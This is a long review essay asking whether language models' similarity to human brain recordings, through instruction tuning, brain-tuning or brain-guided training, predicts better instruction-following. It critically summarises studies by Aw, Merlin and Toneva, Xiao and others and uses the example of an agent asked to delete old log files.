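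The wrong model can even fit the data best. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tests 20 vision models using 4.5 million human judgements about which of several objects is the odd one out. The researchers fitted each model to the judgements, used each to generate artificial judgements, and then checked whether the usual fitting method could identify which model had produced them. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had. If fitting can pick the wrong model even when the true source is among the candidates, a narrow win for one language model over another on brain data is weak evidence that it is more similar to the brain.

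### Whether capable models converge

Some researchers expect these gaps to close without any special effort. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks trained on large and varied data tend towards the same representation, even if some learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's view that the things people see are imperfect copies of an underlying reality. On this view, all capable systems, perhaps including the brain, should form the same picture of the world if they have enough good data, because they are all learning about the same world.

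If that were right, models would become more similar to the brain largely as a by-product of becoming more capable, which would best fit the rival explanation that similarity merely accompanies general ability.

The evidence for convergence depends a good deal on how one measures agreement. One method counts how many nearest neighbours each item shares across two systems. Two models might both place "log file" near "backup file" and "error report" but place all three at different distances from "invoice". The neighbour count could miss that difference, but CKA would detect it.

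Similarity scores can also rise with model size because larger models offer more opportunities for chance matches. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this and reaches a narrower claim, which it calls Aristotelian. According to the summary in *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), agreement about near neighbours still grows with model size after the correction, but the growth in CKA largely disappears. Shi and colleagues rank the measures by how strict a form of agreement each requires. They argue that the original hypothesis claims the strictest form, while its evidence comes from a measure near the least strict end of the ranking.

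*Local* agreement might be enough for parts of the log-file agent's task, such as treating a temporary file much like a log and very unlike a contract. It is less clear that local agreement would help the agent decide which files count as "old".

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also argues, on philosophical grounds, that matching patterns don't show what the patterns represent. If a network produces the same activity for cows and for sandy-coloured horses at dusk, that activity could represent "cow", with some mistakes, or "cow or dim horse", with none. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The paper suggests looking at what a system uses a representation for, which would mean testing models on tasks as well as comparing their activity.

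Some of the overlap between models and brains may also have little to do with human thought. Researchers used language models to predict activity in the visual cortex of four people and six macaques in response to the same 1,000 captioned photographs. The pattern of scores was much the same in both species. Macaques have no language, so the match probably comes from regularities in the visual world that captions describe.

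*Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), by Mineault, who was also lead author on the roadmap behind the safety claim, treats convergence between brains and networks as the default and collects evidence of where they differ. The most obvious difference is that vision networks predict only about half of the variance in neurons in the high-level visual cortex, a share that has hardly changed in ten years. Mineault cites a 2025 study by Linsley, Feng and Serre in which networks that name objects correctly more than about 70 per cent of the time predict these neurons less well than less accurate networks do. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) found that the match with neurons levels off as networks get more data.

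Those two studies reached different results on behaviour. Linsley and colleagues found that the more accurate networks also agreed less with human judgements, while Gokce and Schrimpf found that agreement with human behaviour kept improving after the match with neurons had stopped improving. If the second result carries over to language, a model could behave more like a human without its internal workings becoming more like a brain's.

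Mineault's next gap concerns the geometry of the representations and draws on the York result. Networks seem to have many dimensions that brains lack, and some of these may be brittle features that work on familiar images and fail elsewhere. Supporting this, networks trained on images altered to fool them were easier to predict from brain activity. Other work has found that brains and networks share a small set of dimensions whatever the network's design. Mineault thinks both findings can be true. The shared dimensions carry most of the variation, so common methods such as RSA mostly reflect those and barely reflect the many small dimensions that only the network has.

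### What survives the checks

Part of the match between language models and brains holds up. Hadidi and colleagues confirmed, with whole passages held out for testing, that models that use context predict the brain better than static word embeddings on all three sets of recordings. On the Pereira passages, GPT2-xl also predicted the brain better than position, length and static embeddings combined, but adding GPT2-xl to those features significantly improved the predictions in only about 3.4 per cent of voxels.

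Those sets of recordings are also small. Hadidi and colleagues note that noisy data and few samples put large models at a disadvantage, and that studies with longer stories and more data often find higher brain scores for models that predict text better. The Moth recordings are a fairer test than the Pereira passages because they include many hours of data per person. Feghhi and colleagues expect that the gap between simple features and language models could be much larger there.

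Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, defends the match on the Pereira recordings. The correlations survived when Parra compressed the models' representations, so the number of predictors doesn't explain them, and they also appeared with other measures of similarity. Models trained on human language matched the brain in a way that models trained on protein sequences did not, which rules out the possibility that any large trained network would match the brain. But this test is fairly easy, because static word embeddings also come from human language and would presumably pass.

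Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help people understand how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). For instruction-following, it may be more useful to examine what the models fail to predict. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* reports two main themes in the brain responses that GPT2-xl predicted badly: social and emotional intelligence, and physical common sense. Further training on those themes improved the match with brain responses.

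A colleague would use similar abilities to guess why someone wants the old logs gone and what might break afterwards. The evidence comes only from stories and a model released in 2019, so current models may well have closed some of the gap. But a high overall score could hide a weakness in the areas that matter for vague instructions. *Linguistics and human brain*, a review of the field, notes that few experiments examine conversation, pragmatic reasoning or how people convey what they intend.

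These checks all compare activity, so they can't establish whether the shared part affects what the model does. Testing that requires changing the similarity, as Merlin and Toneva did when they trained a model to lose it. An easier first step is to compare many existing models and see whether the ones that follow instructions better also have higher brain scores. Aw and colleagues did this with instruction-tuned models, but their study is one of the eight that shuffled the data, and Hadidi and colleagues strongly recommend checking whether its results remain when whole passages are held out.

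## Comparing brain similarity with instruction training across models

Aw and colleagues asked whether instruction tuning makes a model's representations more like the brain's. The claim about reliability is the reverse, that making a model more like the brain improves how it follows instructions. Instruction tuning might raise brain similarity as a side effect that contributes nothing to following instructions, just as marathon training lowers a runner's resting pulse, but lowering the pulse with a pill won't make anyone run faster.

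The results can still provide evidence for or against the claim. Instruction tuning makes models much better at doing what people ask. If that improvement depended on brain-like representations, brain similarity should usually rise too. Several teams have tested for this rise, with conflicting results.

### A rise of about 6 per cent

Aw and colleagues compared 8 base models with 17 instruction-tuned versions of them. The models came from the T5 and LLaMA families and had 77 million to 33 billion parameters. The researchers scored them on the Pereira, Blank and Harry Potter recordings, using only the language network. On average, brain similarity was 6.2 per cent higher after tuning. The rise was largest on the Blank stories (8.0 per cent) and smallest on the Harry Potter chapter (3.8 per cent).

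The scores that Aw and colleagues publish for each model show that the rise depends heavily on the family:

| Family | Comparisons of a tuned model with its base | Average change in brain similarity |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 12 | +7.5% |
| LLaMA | 5 | +2.3% |
| GPT-2 (not in the 6.2% average) | 4 | −2.3% |

The two biggest gains, of 17 and 26 per cent, belong to tuned versions of T5-large. Before tuning, T5-large had an oddly low score, below that of a T5 model less than a third of its size, because it matched the Blank recordings poorly. Without those two comparisons, the average gain across T5 and LLaMA would be about 4 per cent.

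LLaMA models may have had little room to improve, because their base versions scored between 0.220 and 0.227 and the estimated noise ceiling was 0.224. But the largest T5 model scored above that estimate, at 0.246, before tuning. All four GPT-2 models became slightly less similar to the brain after tuning. Aw and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because they performed close to chance on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and were perhaps too small to learn much from the tuning.

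Instruction tuning gives a model extra text to learn from as well as practice at following instructions. To separate the two effects, Aw and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples, in two separate runs. One example contains the instruction "Write a short paragraph about the given topic", a topic (the importance of renewable energy), and a finished paragraph. The second run used the same examples with the instructions removed. Brain similarity rose in both runs, but more in the run with instructions. They conclude that the extra text and the practice at following instructions both contribute.

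This is the most informative experiment in the paper, because the two models have the same size, the same design and almost the same training text. However, it covers only one pair of models and one collection of examples. Deleting the instructions also makes the remaining text harder to understand, so the second model may have learned less from it for that reason. The instruction about renewable energy leaves little for the model to infer, so a model could become very good at instructions like that without getting any better at working out what an instruction leaves unsaid, such as which log files are old.

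Aw and colleagues also checked whether tuning made the models behave more like human readers. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 179 people read stories on a screen, pressing a button to reveal each word. The time people spent on a word indicated how hard they found it. The researchers compared these times with each model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a word. Tuning did not generally improve the match with reading times, which stayed the same or got worse for half of the models. In the smallest T5 model, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.05. Reading speed is a narrow kind of behaviour, but the result shows that a model can become more similar to the brain on one measure without behaving more like a person on another.

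### No rise among fifty readers

Gao, Ma and colleagues reached a different answer in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (2025). (They are not the Gao and colleagues who scanned people reading under six conditions.) Models of the same size matched people's brain activity and eye movements about equally well with or without instruction tuning. The study used the Reading Brain recordings, in which 50 people read five short science articles in a scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. The models included LLaMA at four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and two tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna, at 7 and 13 billion. Brain similarity rose with size up to 65 billion parameters.

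Gao, Ma and colleagues predicted brain activity from attention weights instead of the usual layer activity. Transformers contain many components called attention heads, which set how much weight each earlier word gets when the model processes the current one. In "delete the old log files", for example, a head might give "log" a large weight when the model reaches "files".

The readers saw whole sentences, and their eyes jumped around. One person reading "Could humans live on Mars some day" looked at "humans", went back to "Could", returned to "humans" and then skipped "live". A model that takes in the words in order has no matching sequence of layer activity. The researchers therefore predicted the brain activity at each moment when the eyes jumped back to an earlier word from the model's attention weight between the same two words.

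Another of their tests may explain why they found no effect of tuning. On plain sentences, most tuned models had nearly the same attention weights as their base versions. The researchers then put an instruction such as "Please translate this sentence into German:" in front of each sentence. The tuned models' attention to the sentence changed, while the base models' attention did not show this sensitivity. Adding five random words instead did not produce the same difference between tuned and base models. So tuning had mostly changed how the models respond to an instruction. But the people in the scanner were just reading, and the comparison with their brains used plain sentences, where tuning had made the least difference.

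Gao, Ma and colleagues repeated the analysis with LLaMA 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and recordings of people listening to a Chinese audiobook. Model size again affected the match with brain activity, but tuning did not. The listeners then answered multiple-choice questions in the scanner, which is a little like carrying out a request. On those recordings, the base model scored higher at 8 billion parameters (0.219 against 0.211) and the tuned model scored higher at 70 billion (0.259 against 0.243). The researchers see no consistent advantage for tuning in these results. They accept that tuned models might match people better if people did tasks that resembled the tuning, but they knew of no public recordings of that kind.

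### What could reconcile the two results

The studies used different recordings, examined different parts of the brain (Gao, Ma and colleagues looked at the whole brain) and compared different things inside the model. The choice of models may matter most, because most of the rise that Aw and colleagues found came from T5, which the later study didn't test. The two teams hardly disagree on the models they both scored. In Aw and colleagues' figures, Vicuna was about 1 per cent less similar to the brain than LLaMA at 7 billion parameters and 4 per cent more similar at 13 billion.

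Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, tested the same pairs with a third method. They used RSA to compare the last-layer activity of 23 models with the Pereira recordings. Vicuna scored about 5 per cent higher than LLaMA at the smaller size and 9 per cent higher at the larger one. Across all the families, tuned models beat their base versions in 13 of 14 comparisons. This fits the idea that tuning changes a model's activity more than its attention to plain text. However, the recordings came from only five people, and the researchers used 1,000 random voxels from each person's brain, which is a crude way to look for a small effect.

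Ren and colleagues also found that similarity rose when they put "Please complete the following text:" in front of each sentence, and they took this as a sign that clear prompts bring models closer to human intentions. That goes too far, because the prompt made the model's activity more like that of people in a scanner who were reading attentively, not completing text.

In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest a subtler explanation. Training can, they propose, change which parts of the brain a model matches while leaving the average match almost unchanged. They turned each of three base models into six experts, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. They made one set of experts through further training and another by prompting the model to focus on the domain.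 Then they tested whether each expert was the best of the six at predicting activity in the brain areas that earlier studies link to its domain.

The experts ranked above chance in their own areas in all 18 combinations of model, method and set of recordings, and significantly so in 12. The effect seems to depend on the content of the prompts or training text, since prompts that made the model an expert in vintage typewriter restoration, or training on text in pirate English, did not reliably produce it. The effect is also tiny. With LLaMA and prompts, an expert's correlation with activity in its own areas was about 0.0014 higher than the other experts'. Over the whole brain, turning LLaMA into experts changed its accuracy by 0.1 per cent with prompts and 1.0 per cent with training, and neither change was significant.

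Sourati and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why Gao, Ma and colleagues saw no benefit from tuning. It can be only part of the reason, because Gao, Ma and colleagues also looked for individual brain areas where tuned and base models differed and found none. The idea still matters for instruction-following, because a model's match to the areas involved in reasoning and in thinking about other people could improve or worsen without visibly changing its overall score.

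*Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) comes closer than the other papers to measuring brain similarity and ability together. It covers 14 open models and reports that instruction tuning raised both their performance on a sentence-understanding task and their match with fMRI recordings, and that the two were correlated. But understanding an instruction doesn't give a model the information that the instruction leaves out.

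### Grammar comes early, common sense comes late

Researchers can also investigate what a brain score measures by following a model through its first training and seeing which abilities grow along with the score. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) did this with Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study tested eight models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, each at 34 points as it learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Three of the researchers had also worked on Aw and colleagues' study. This time they held out whole topics or stories for testing. On the Pereira recordings, this halved the raw scores of trained models compared with shuffling the sentences before choosing which to hold out.

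Brain similarity stayed flat at first, then rose steeply, peaked after about 8 billion tokens and hardly changed for the rest of training. Scores on grammar tests followed a similar course. Scores on tests of world knowledge, social reasoning and physical common sense started to rise later and kept rising after brain similarity had levelled off. Brain similarity was significantly more closely related to grammar scores than to these other scores. In a separate model, SmolLM2, brain similarity stayed roughly level between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens.

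This suggests that the brain score is a poor measure of the abilities the log-file agent needs. A model that has only just mastered grammar can tell that the user wants the files deleted, not the server. But knowing that someone may need old logs after an outage takes world knowledge, which the models kept acquiring while their brain scores stayed flat.

The reason may be that the researchers' main results all compare models with the brain's language network. They expect the multiple-demand network to be more closely related to reasoning, but they couldn't test this with the available recordings. So the finding is evidence against using the standard brain score to predict intent recovery, but it doesn't show whether a score from other brain areas would do better. Also, none of the Pythia models had been instruction-tuned.

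AlKhamissi and colleagues also raise doubts about CKA and RSA, two methods that other teams use. They fed a trained model random strings of tokens instead of the text that people had read, which should have sharply lowered its score. CKA gave the random strings about the same score as the real text, and RSA separated the two less clearly than regression did. This weakens the results of Ren and colleagues, who relied on RSA, and the RSA and CKA checks by Aw and colleagues.

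### Training for reasoning and for creativity

Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, and this training may affect brain similarity differently from instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the little evidence on this. The study used brain scans of 170 people recorded while they thought of original uses for everyday objects, such as writing on a kite, rather than while they read or listened. The researchers gave the models the same instructions and used RSA to compare them with brain areas associated with coming up with ideas.

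They then split the human recordings by how creative other people had rated each answer, and compared several versions of one LLaMA model. Once the models had begun to answer, the ordinary instruction-tuned version matched the brain activity for both the more and less creative answers. A version trained for creativity matched only the activity for the more creative ones. A version trained on the written-out reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, correlated negatively with the activity for the more creative answers. The pattern held only partly in a second family of models.

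Ismayilzada and colleagues worry that training for reasoning may reduce models' ability to produce varied ideas. A shift away from creative brain activity might not be a loss when an instruction is underspecified, because an agent that chose the most original reading of "old log files" could do harm. The result shows that the same training can raise a model's match with one set of brain recordings and lower it with another, so a claim that a model is "similar to the brain" should specify whose brain and which task.

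In the study, brain similarity also correlated with model size (r = 0.55) and with how creative the models' own answers were (r = 0.52). Both correlations appeared after the model had read the task but before it answered. They weakened once it had written a response, although they stayed positive within one family of models. If the same happens with instructions, similarity measured while a model reads a request may predict poorly what it does next.

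### How much size can explain

Model size could produce a strong correlation between brain similarity and instruction-following, even if the two had nothing else in common. Aw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between brain similarity and size (measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters), and larger models also tend to follow instructions better. If, for illustration, instruction-following had a correlation of 0.8 with size, then size alone would produce a correlation of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 between brain similarity and instruction-following. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.80 across the same models could therefore attribute nearly all of it to size.

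A partial correlation measures what is left after taking size into account. Write B for brain similarity, F for instruction-following and S for size. Then

r(B, F given S) = (r_BF − r_BS × r_FS) / √((1 − r_BS²)(1 − r_FS²))

With the numbers above, this is

(0.80 − 0.76) / √((1 − 0.9025)(1 − 0.64)) = 0.04 / 0.187 = 0.21

The impressive 0.80 has shrunk to a weak 0.21. With 17 models, the number of tuned models that Aw and colleagues had, a partial correlation would need to be about 0.5 before anyone could confidently distinguish it from zero. The answer also swings widely with the assumed link between size and instruction-following:

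| Correlation of instruction-following with size (assumed) | Correlation that size alone would produce | What remains of an observed 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.05 |

Because brain similarity and size are closely related in these models, a small error in any of the correlations could make a strong result disappear. Adding more models of the same kind would help only slowly. Comparing models of equal size that differ in brain similarity would be better.

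This problem affects Aw and colleagues' conclusion that world knowledge is a key factor in brain similarity. They found a correlation of 0.81 between brain similarity and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But in their published scores, MMLU results also have a correlation of about 0.88 with model size. Holding size fixed reduces the 0.81 to about −0.16, so these models provide no evidence that knowledge matters apart from size. Ren and colleagues report that brain similarity is highly correlated with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. These ratings are closer to a measure of instruction-following than MMLU scores are, but size could also explain this correlation, because the larger models in their study tended to have higher brain similarity.

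Size may raise the brain score without making a model more like a brain, because larger models usually give the regression more predictors. When AlKhamissi and colleagues took the same number of units from every Pythia model, average brain similarity fell between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Gao, Ma and colleagues used one predictor for each attention head in a layer, so the smallest GPT-2 model had 12 and the largest LLaMA had 64. This difference could account for some of the benefit they found from size. The number of predictors can't explain why tuning made no difference, because a tuned model has as many heads as its base version.

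The number of predictors probably doesn't fully explain why larger models score higher on brain similarity. Aw and colleagues reduced every model's activity to ten dimensions for the Harry Potter recordings, and brain similarity still rose strongly with size. Whatever the cause, comparing models that differ in size, family and training data can't isolate the contribution of brain similarity. Merlin and Toneva avoided much of this difficulty by deliberately changing brain similarity and comparing two versions of the same model.

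## Raising or lowering brain similarity on purpose

In an intervention, researchers copy a model and change the copy's brain similarity. If the copy then does worse at a task than the original, the cause can't be its size, family or initial training, because the two models share these.

Training that raises or lowers a model's brain score also has side effects, because it changes the representations the model uses for everything else it does. Each experiment therefore depends on a good control, usually a copy of the model that goes through the same training without the real brain data. It also matters whether training on something other than brain data would have worked just as well, since developers could then get the benefit without a brain scanner.

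### Training a model to lose its match

Merlin and Toneva worked with three small models: BERT, GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They used the Harry Potter recordings and, separately, recordings of six people who read 11 Moth stories. They trained separate copies of each model for each reader.

Each copy had two output parts, called heads. One predicted words, as before, and the other predicted the reader's brain activity from the model's representations. In ordinary training, an error signal called the gradient passes back from a head into the model and determines how each parameter should change to improve the head's predictions. Merlin and Toneva placed a gradient reversal layer between the brain head and the model, which flips the sign of that signal. The head keeps learning to predict the brain, while the model changes in whatever way makes the prediction harder. If θ stands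 for the model's parameters and η for the size of a training step, each step is roughly

θ ← θ − η(0.1 × ∂L_words/∂θ − 10 × ∂L_brain/∂θ)

L_words is the error in predicting words, and L_brain is the error in predicting the brain. The minus sign in front of L_brain produces the reversal. With a plus sign, the same step would make the model better at predicting the brain.

For L_brain, the researchers used the negative of the squared correlation between predicted and real activity. Squaring matters because a correlation of −0.5 carries as much information about the brain as one of +0.5. Training that pushed the correlation below zero would leave that information in the model, so it has to push the correlation towards zero instead.

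The control copies, which Merlin and Toneva call "brain preserving", went through the same procedure, including the reversal, but with the brain images shuffled so that each passage was paired with an image from another moment. The shuffled images had no systematic relation to the text, so the reversal had little to remove. Merlin and Toneva compared a reader's two copies only if the misaligned copy had a significantly lower brain score and the two did not differ significantly at predicting words. With BERT and the Harry Potter recordings, the copies for six of the eight readers met both conditions.

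### The results on 200 language tasks

Merlin and Toneva used Holmes, a collection of more than 200 datasets about language, to see what the misaligned copies had lost. For each dataset, researchers freeze the model and train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect some property of language in the model's representations. Given the sentence "And then, the cucumber was hurled into the air", one probe should label "cucumber" as a singular noun, and another should detect that the sentence contains no negation.

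The researchers ran every probe six times with different random starting points. A copy won on a dataset only if its scores were significantly higher than the other copy's. They averaged these wins over pairs of copies trained on different parts of the text to get a win rate. If the brain-preserving copy won in three pairs out of four and the fourth showed no significant difference, it would score 0.75 and the misaligned copy 0. The win rate measures how consistently one copy beats the other, but not by how much.

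Averaged over the three models and two sets of recordings, the brain-preserving copies won significantly more often. The separate results are less even:

| Model and recordings | Did losing the match significantly hurt overall? | Did brain-tuning significantly beat the untouched model overall? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Harry Potter | Yes | No |
| BERT, Moth | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2, Harry Potter | Narrowly missed (p = 0.055) | No |
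| GPT-2, Moth | Inconsistent | Yes |
| Llama, Harry Potter | Yes | Yes |
| Llama, Moth | Yes | Yes |

The result for GPT-2 is probably inconsistent because the intervention was weak. The reversal significantly lowered brain similarity for only three of the six Moth readers.

Holmes sorts its tasks into syntax, semantics, morphology (the forms of words), reasoning and discourse. On average, the brain-preserving copies did better in all five areas, but none of the differences was significant. BERT did worse in every area with the Harry Potter recordings. Llama did worse in syntax and semantics with one set of recordings, and in syntax and morphology with the other. So there is fairly good evidence that losing the match with the brain does some damage, but much weaker evidence about which abilities suffer.

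The right-hand column of the table covers brain-tuning, which means training a model further to predict brain recordings better. Merlin and Toneva did this by removing the reversal. The brain-tuned copies beat the brain-preserving ones in all six settings, and their average lead was significant in syntax and semantics.

This comparison is weakened by the fact that the brain-preserving copies had been through the reversal and the brain-tuned ones hadn't, so they differed in more than whether the scans matched the text. With GPT-2 and the Harry Potter recordings, brain-tuning significantly raised brain similarity for only two of the eight readers, yet the brain-tuned copies still did clearly better on the language tasks. Some of their lead may come from skipping the reversal. A fairer control would be a copy trained to predict scrambled scans without the reversal.

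Comparing the brain-tuned copies with the untouched model avoids that problem but introduces another, because the brain-tuned copies also had extra training on the stories. In this comparison, the brain-tuned copies did significantly better in four of six settings, and Merlin and Toneva report that the untouched model did better in some settings.

### From language tasks to instructions

Merlin and Toneva's experiment supports the claim that a model needs some of the information that also happens to predict brain recordings. This is narrower than their conclusion that brain similarity is necessary for maintaining linguistic competence.

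Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length predicted part of the Pereira recordings, and it is also one of the properties Holmes tests under syntax. If a reversal removed information about sentence length, the brain score and a syntax score could fall together, even though knowing a sentence's length is not especially brain-like. The same could be true of richer information, such as the topic of a passage or who did what to whom. All of this information is in the text, and the brain responds to it because the person is reading that text.

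The brain-misaligned copy may do worse simply because it lost information about the text. Comparing it with a copy trained against scrambled scans can't rule this out, because that copy loses hardly any. A stricter control would use the same reversed training to remove a similar amount of information chosen without brain scans, such as the information that predicts a fixed list of word meanings. If the brain-misaligned copy still did worse, the information removed using brain recordings would be especially important.

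The check on word prediction is also limited. It used held-out parts of the same stories, and finding no significant difference between two copies doesn't prove that they predict words equally well.

None of the three models had learned to follow instructions. BERT fills in missing words and can't carry out a request. Probes measure whether information is present in a model, which is only weak evidence that the model uses it. An agent asked to delete old log files could represent that "old" describes the files and still delete last week's.

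The removal results are relevant to the log-file agent because a model that had lost information about syntax might confuse the server it should copy from with the one it should copy to. But the harm from losing something doesn't imply a benefit from having more of it. People who get no vitamin C fall ill, for example, yet extra vitamin C does little for people who already get enough. Finding out whether a capable model gains from more brain similarity requires experiments that raise it.

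### Speech models trained on scans

Some of the first clear gains from brain-tuning came in speech models, which take in sound instead of text. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva reported in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) that brain similarity rose along with performance on several tasks.

In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) extended the method from one listener at a time to several. They trained two speech models, each with 90 million parameters, to predict the brain activity of three people who had listened to the Moth stories. Brain similarity in language areas rose by up to 50 per cent. It also rose for people whose scans were not used in training, including 16 listeners from the Narratives collection, so the models had learned something common to different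 brains.

The controls suit the question here better than scrambled scans do. One model had extra training on the same audio without brain data. Another learned to predict the representations of Llama 2, a text model, instead of brain activity. Moussa and Toneva used probes to test the models on recognising speech sounds and classifying sentences by type. The brain-tuned models never did worse than the originals, and they improved as the researchers added scans. With enough scans, they matched the model that learned from Llama 2.

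The model trained on Llama 2 did just as well on the tasks, with less data and no brain scanner. Neither it nor the other control gained as much brain similarity, so the extra similarity was apparently not what the tasks required. Llama 2's own representations partly match the brain, so this doesn't show that brain-like information is useless, only that a developer could get the same benefit on these tasks more cheaply. Recognising speech sounds is also very different from working out what a speaker wants.

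### Guiding models with scans of people reasoning

*Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) used brain scans of ten people solving problems rather than just reading or listening. Each of the 70 problems gave three premises and a conclusion, and the person pressed a button to say whether the conclusion followed. The problems used made-up words so that people couldn't rely on general knowledge. For example, if all blons are pink and Ken is a blon, then Ken is pink.

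Ten language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters solved the same problems. Their representations predicted activity in the brain's reasoning areas at about 76 per cent of the noise ceiling. Half of the problems were about categories, like the one with the blons, and half were about orderings, such as who is slower than whom. Within either type alone, the score fell to about 27 per cent. Much of the overall score came from models and brains both separating the two types, and a coarse division like this can inflate any similarity score.

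Xiao and colleagues then used the scans to correct the models' mistakes. They first fitted an encoding model with weights W. For a problem that a language model got wrong and a person got right, let r be the model's representation and v the person's brain response. In one version of the method, they moved r in the direction

Wᵀ(v − Wr)

The term in brackets is the part of the brain response that the model's representation fails to predict, and Wᵀ maps it back into the representation's coordinates. Repeatedly moving the representation a small step in that direction makes it predict that person's brain activity on that problem more accurately.

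This procedure corrected every mistake in six models, but the test made that easier. The only possible answers were "True" and "False", and a problem counted as solved if the procedure worked with any one of the ten people's scans. The procedure also checked the answer every five steps and stopped as soon as it was correct. An agent deciding which logs to delete couldn't do this, because it has no answer key. When Xiao and colleagues applied a similar procedure to answers that were already right, it made up to 38 per cent of them wrong.

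Still, the procedure corrected far fewer mistakes within the same limits when random numbers replaced the scans, so the brain data contributed something. Applying the average of the successful moves also helped four of the six models on new problems, where nobody stopped the procedure at the right answer.

The fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to developers. Xiao and colleagues trained all ten models on the correct answers, with and without brain guidance. Guidance raised accuracy on new problems by an average of 2.2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 to 6.4. The 13-point gain in their abstract comes from one model on a different type of logic problem, and is the difference between the best of five guided runs and the best of five unguided ones.

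Replacing the scans with random numbers also improved on training with answers alone, because the method draws on the structure of the model's own representations as well. Real scans helped significantly more than random numbers, while using the correct answers as the target for the representations did no better than random numbers. These results are the strongest evidence among these studies that brain recordings can supply something a simple substitute doesn't. However, Xiao and colleagues didn't try the kind of substitute that worked for speech, the representations of another language model. A larger model that solves these problems easily might guide a smaller one as well as the scans did.

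The gains also did not depend on a higher brain score. After training, the models' representations matched the scans better on the measure used in training, but the standard brain score did not rise consistently. Xiao and colleagues point out that people got only 86 per cent of the problems right, so a more accurate model needn't resemble them more overall. Brain recordings can therefore be useful training data even if brain similarity, as researchers usually measure it, isn't what makes a model better. This result gives no reason to expect that, of two finished models, the one with the higher brain score will reason better.

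### Experts named after brain networks

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, report a larger average gain, of 6.42 percentage points. They used three multimodal models, which process video, sound and text together. Neuroscientists often divide the outer layer of the brain into seven networks, including one for vision and one that supports attention. To copy this division of labour, the researchers gave each model seven small add-on modules, called experts, one for each network.

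To train the experts, Zhang and colleagues used brain scans of four people watching the sitcom *Friends* and cut the episodes into eight-second clips. They labelled each clip with the brain network that was most active compared with its usual level. An AI model then wrote a question about the clip, in multiple-choice form, meant to require that network's abilities, and a second AI model checked the question. Each expert learned only from the questions for its own network.

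In a second stage, the researchers trained the experts on half of each of five public benchmarks about sound, music and video, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The 6.42-point gain is relative to the original models, which did not get this benchmark training. Experts that started from random values and went through only the second stage gained about 3.2 points, half as much.

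The other half, 3.26 points, may come from the brain-based grouping. But the brain-based experts were also trained on the *Friends* questions, and the random ones weren't. Training on more than two thousand extra questions about video and sound might improve scores on video and sound benchmarks however the questions are grouped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose training experts on the same questions, grouped without using the brain. Until someone does that, we can't tell whether a non-brain grouping would have done worse.

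There are reasons to doubt that the grouping had much effect. Labels made from two of the viewers matched labels made from the other two for 35 per cent of clips, against 14 per cent by chance. On most of the public benchmarks, weighting the experts by predicted brain activity added little. It did help on the *Friends* questions, where sending questions to the wrong experts lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points. But with any consistent grouping, an expert will tend to do better on the kind of question it was trained on.

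In one model, Qwen3-Omni, Zhang and colleagues switched off 98 internal features that tracked brain activity especially well. The model's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 61 to 52 per cent, while switching off 98 comparison features lowered it by about half a point. Across all five benchmarks, switching off the brain-related features lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points more than switching off the comparison features. In the other two models, this difference was close to zero. The comparison features were somewhat less active than the brain-related ones, which could account for part of the difference.

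### No tests on instructions

None of these studies tested whether a brain-tuned or brain-guided model is better at following instructions or handling ambiguous requests. One of the benchmarks Zhang and colleagues used includes questions that test instruction-following, but they kept only multiple-choice questions with up to four options, which excluded the instruction-following questions.

The logic problems that Xiao and colleagues used are almost the opposite of an underspecified instruction. The premises contain everything needed to solve them, and the made-up words are meant to keep solvers from using outside knowledge. The log-file agent needs outside knowledge about what people usually mean by "old" and what they would hate to lose.

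None of the researchers compared brain recordings with records of human behaviour as training data either, a comparison Mineault and colleagues had asked for in their roadmap. Behavioural data is far cheaper, and developers already use it on a large scale to train models such as Centaur, which learned from people's choices in psychology experiments rather than from brain scans.

Part of the obstacle is the lack of brain scans of people dealing with vague requests. For reasoning, *Toward a Reasoning Curriculum for Brain-Trained Foundation Models* proposes starting with simple, narrow experiments and building up to more complex, open-ended ones.

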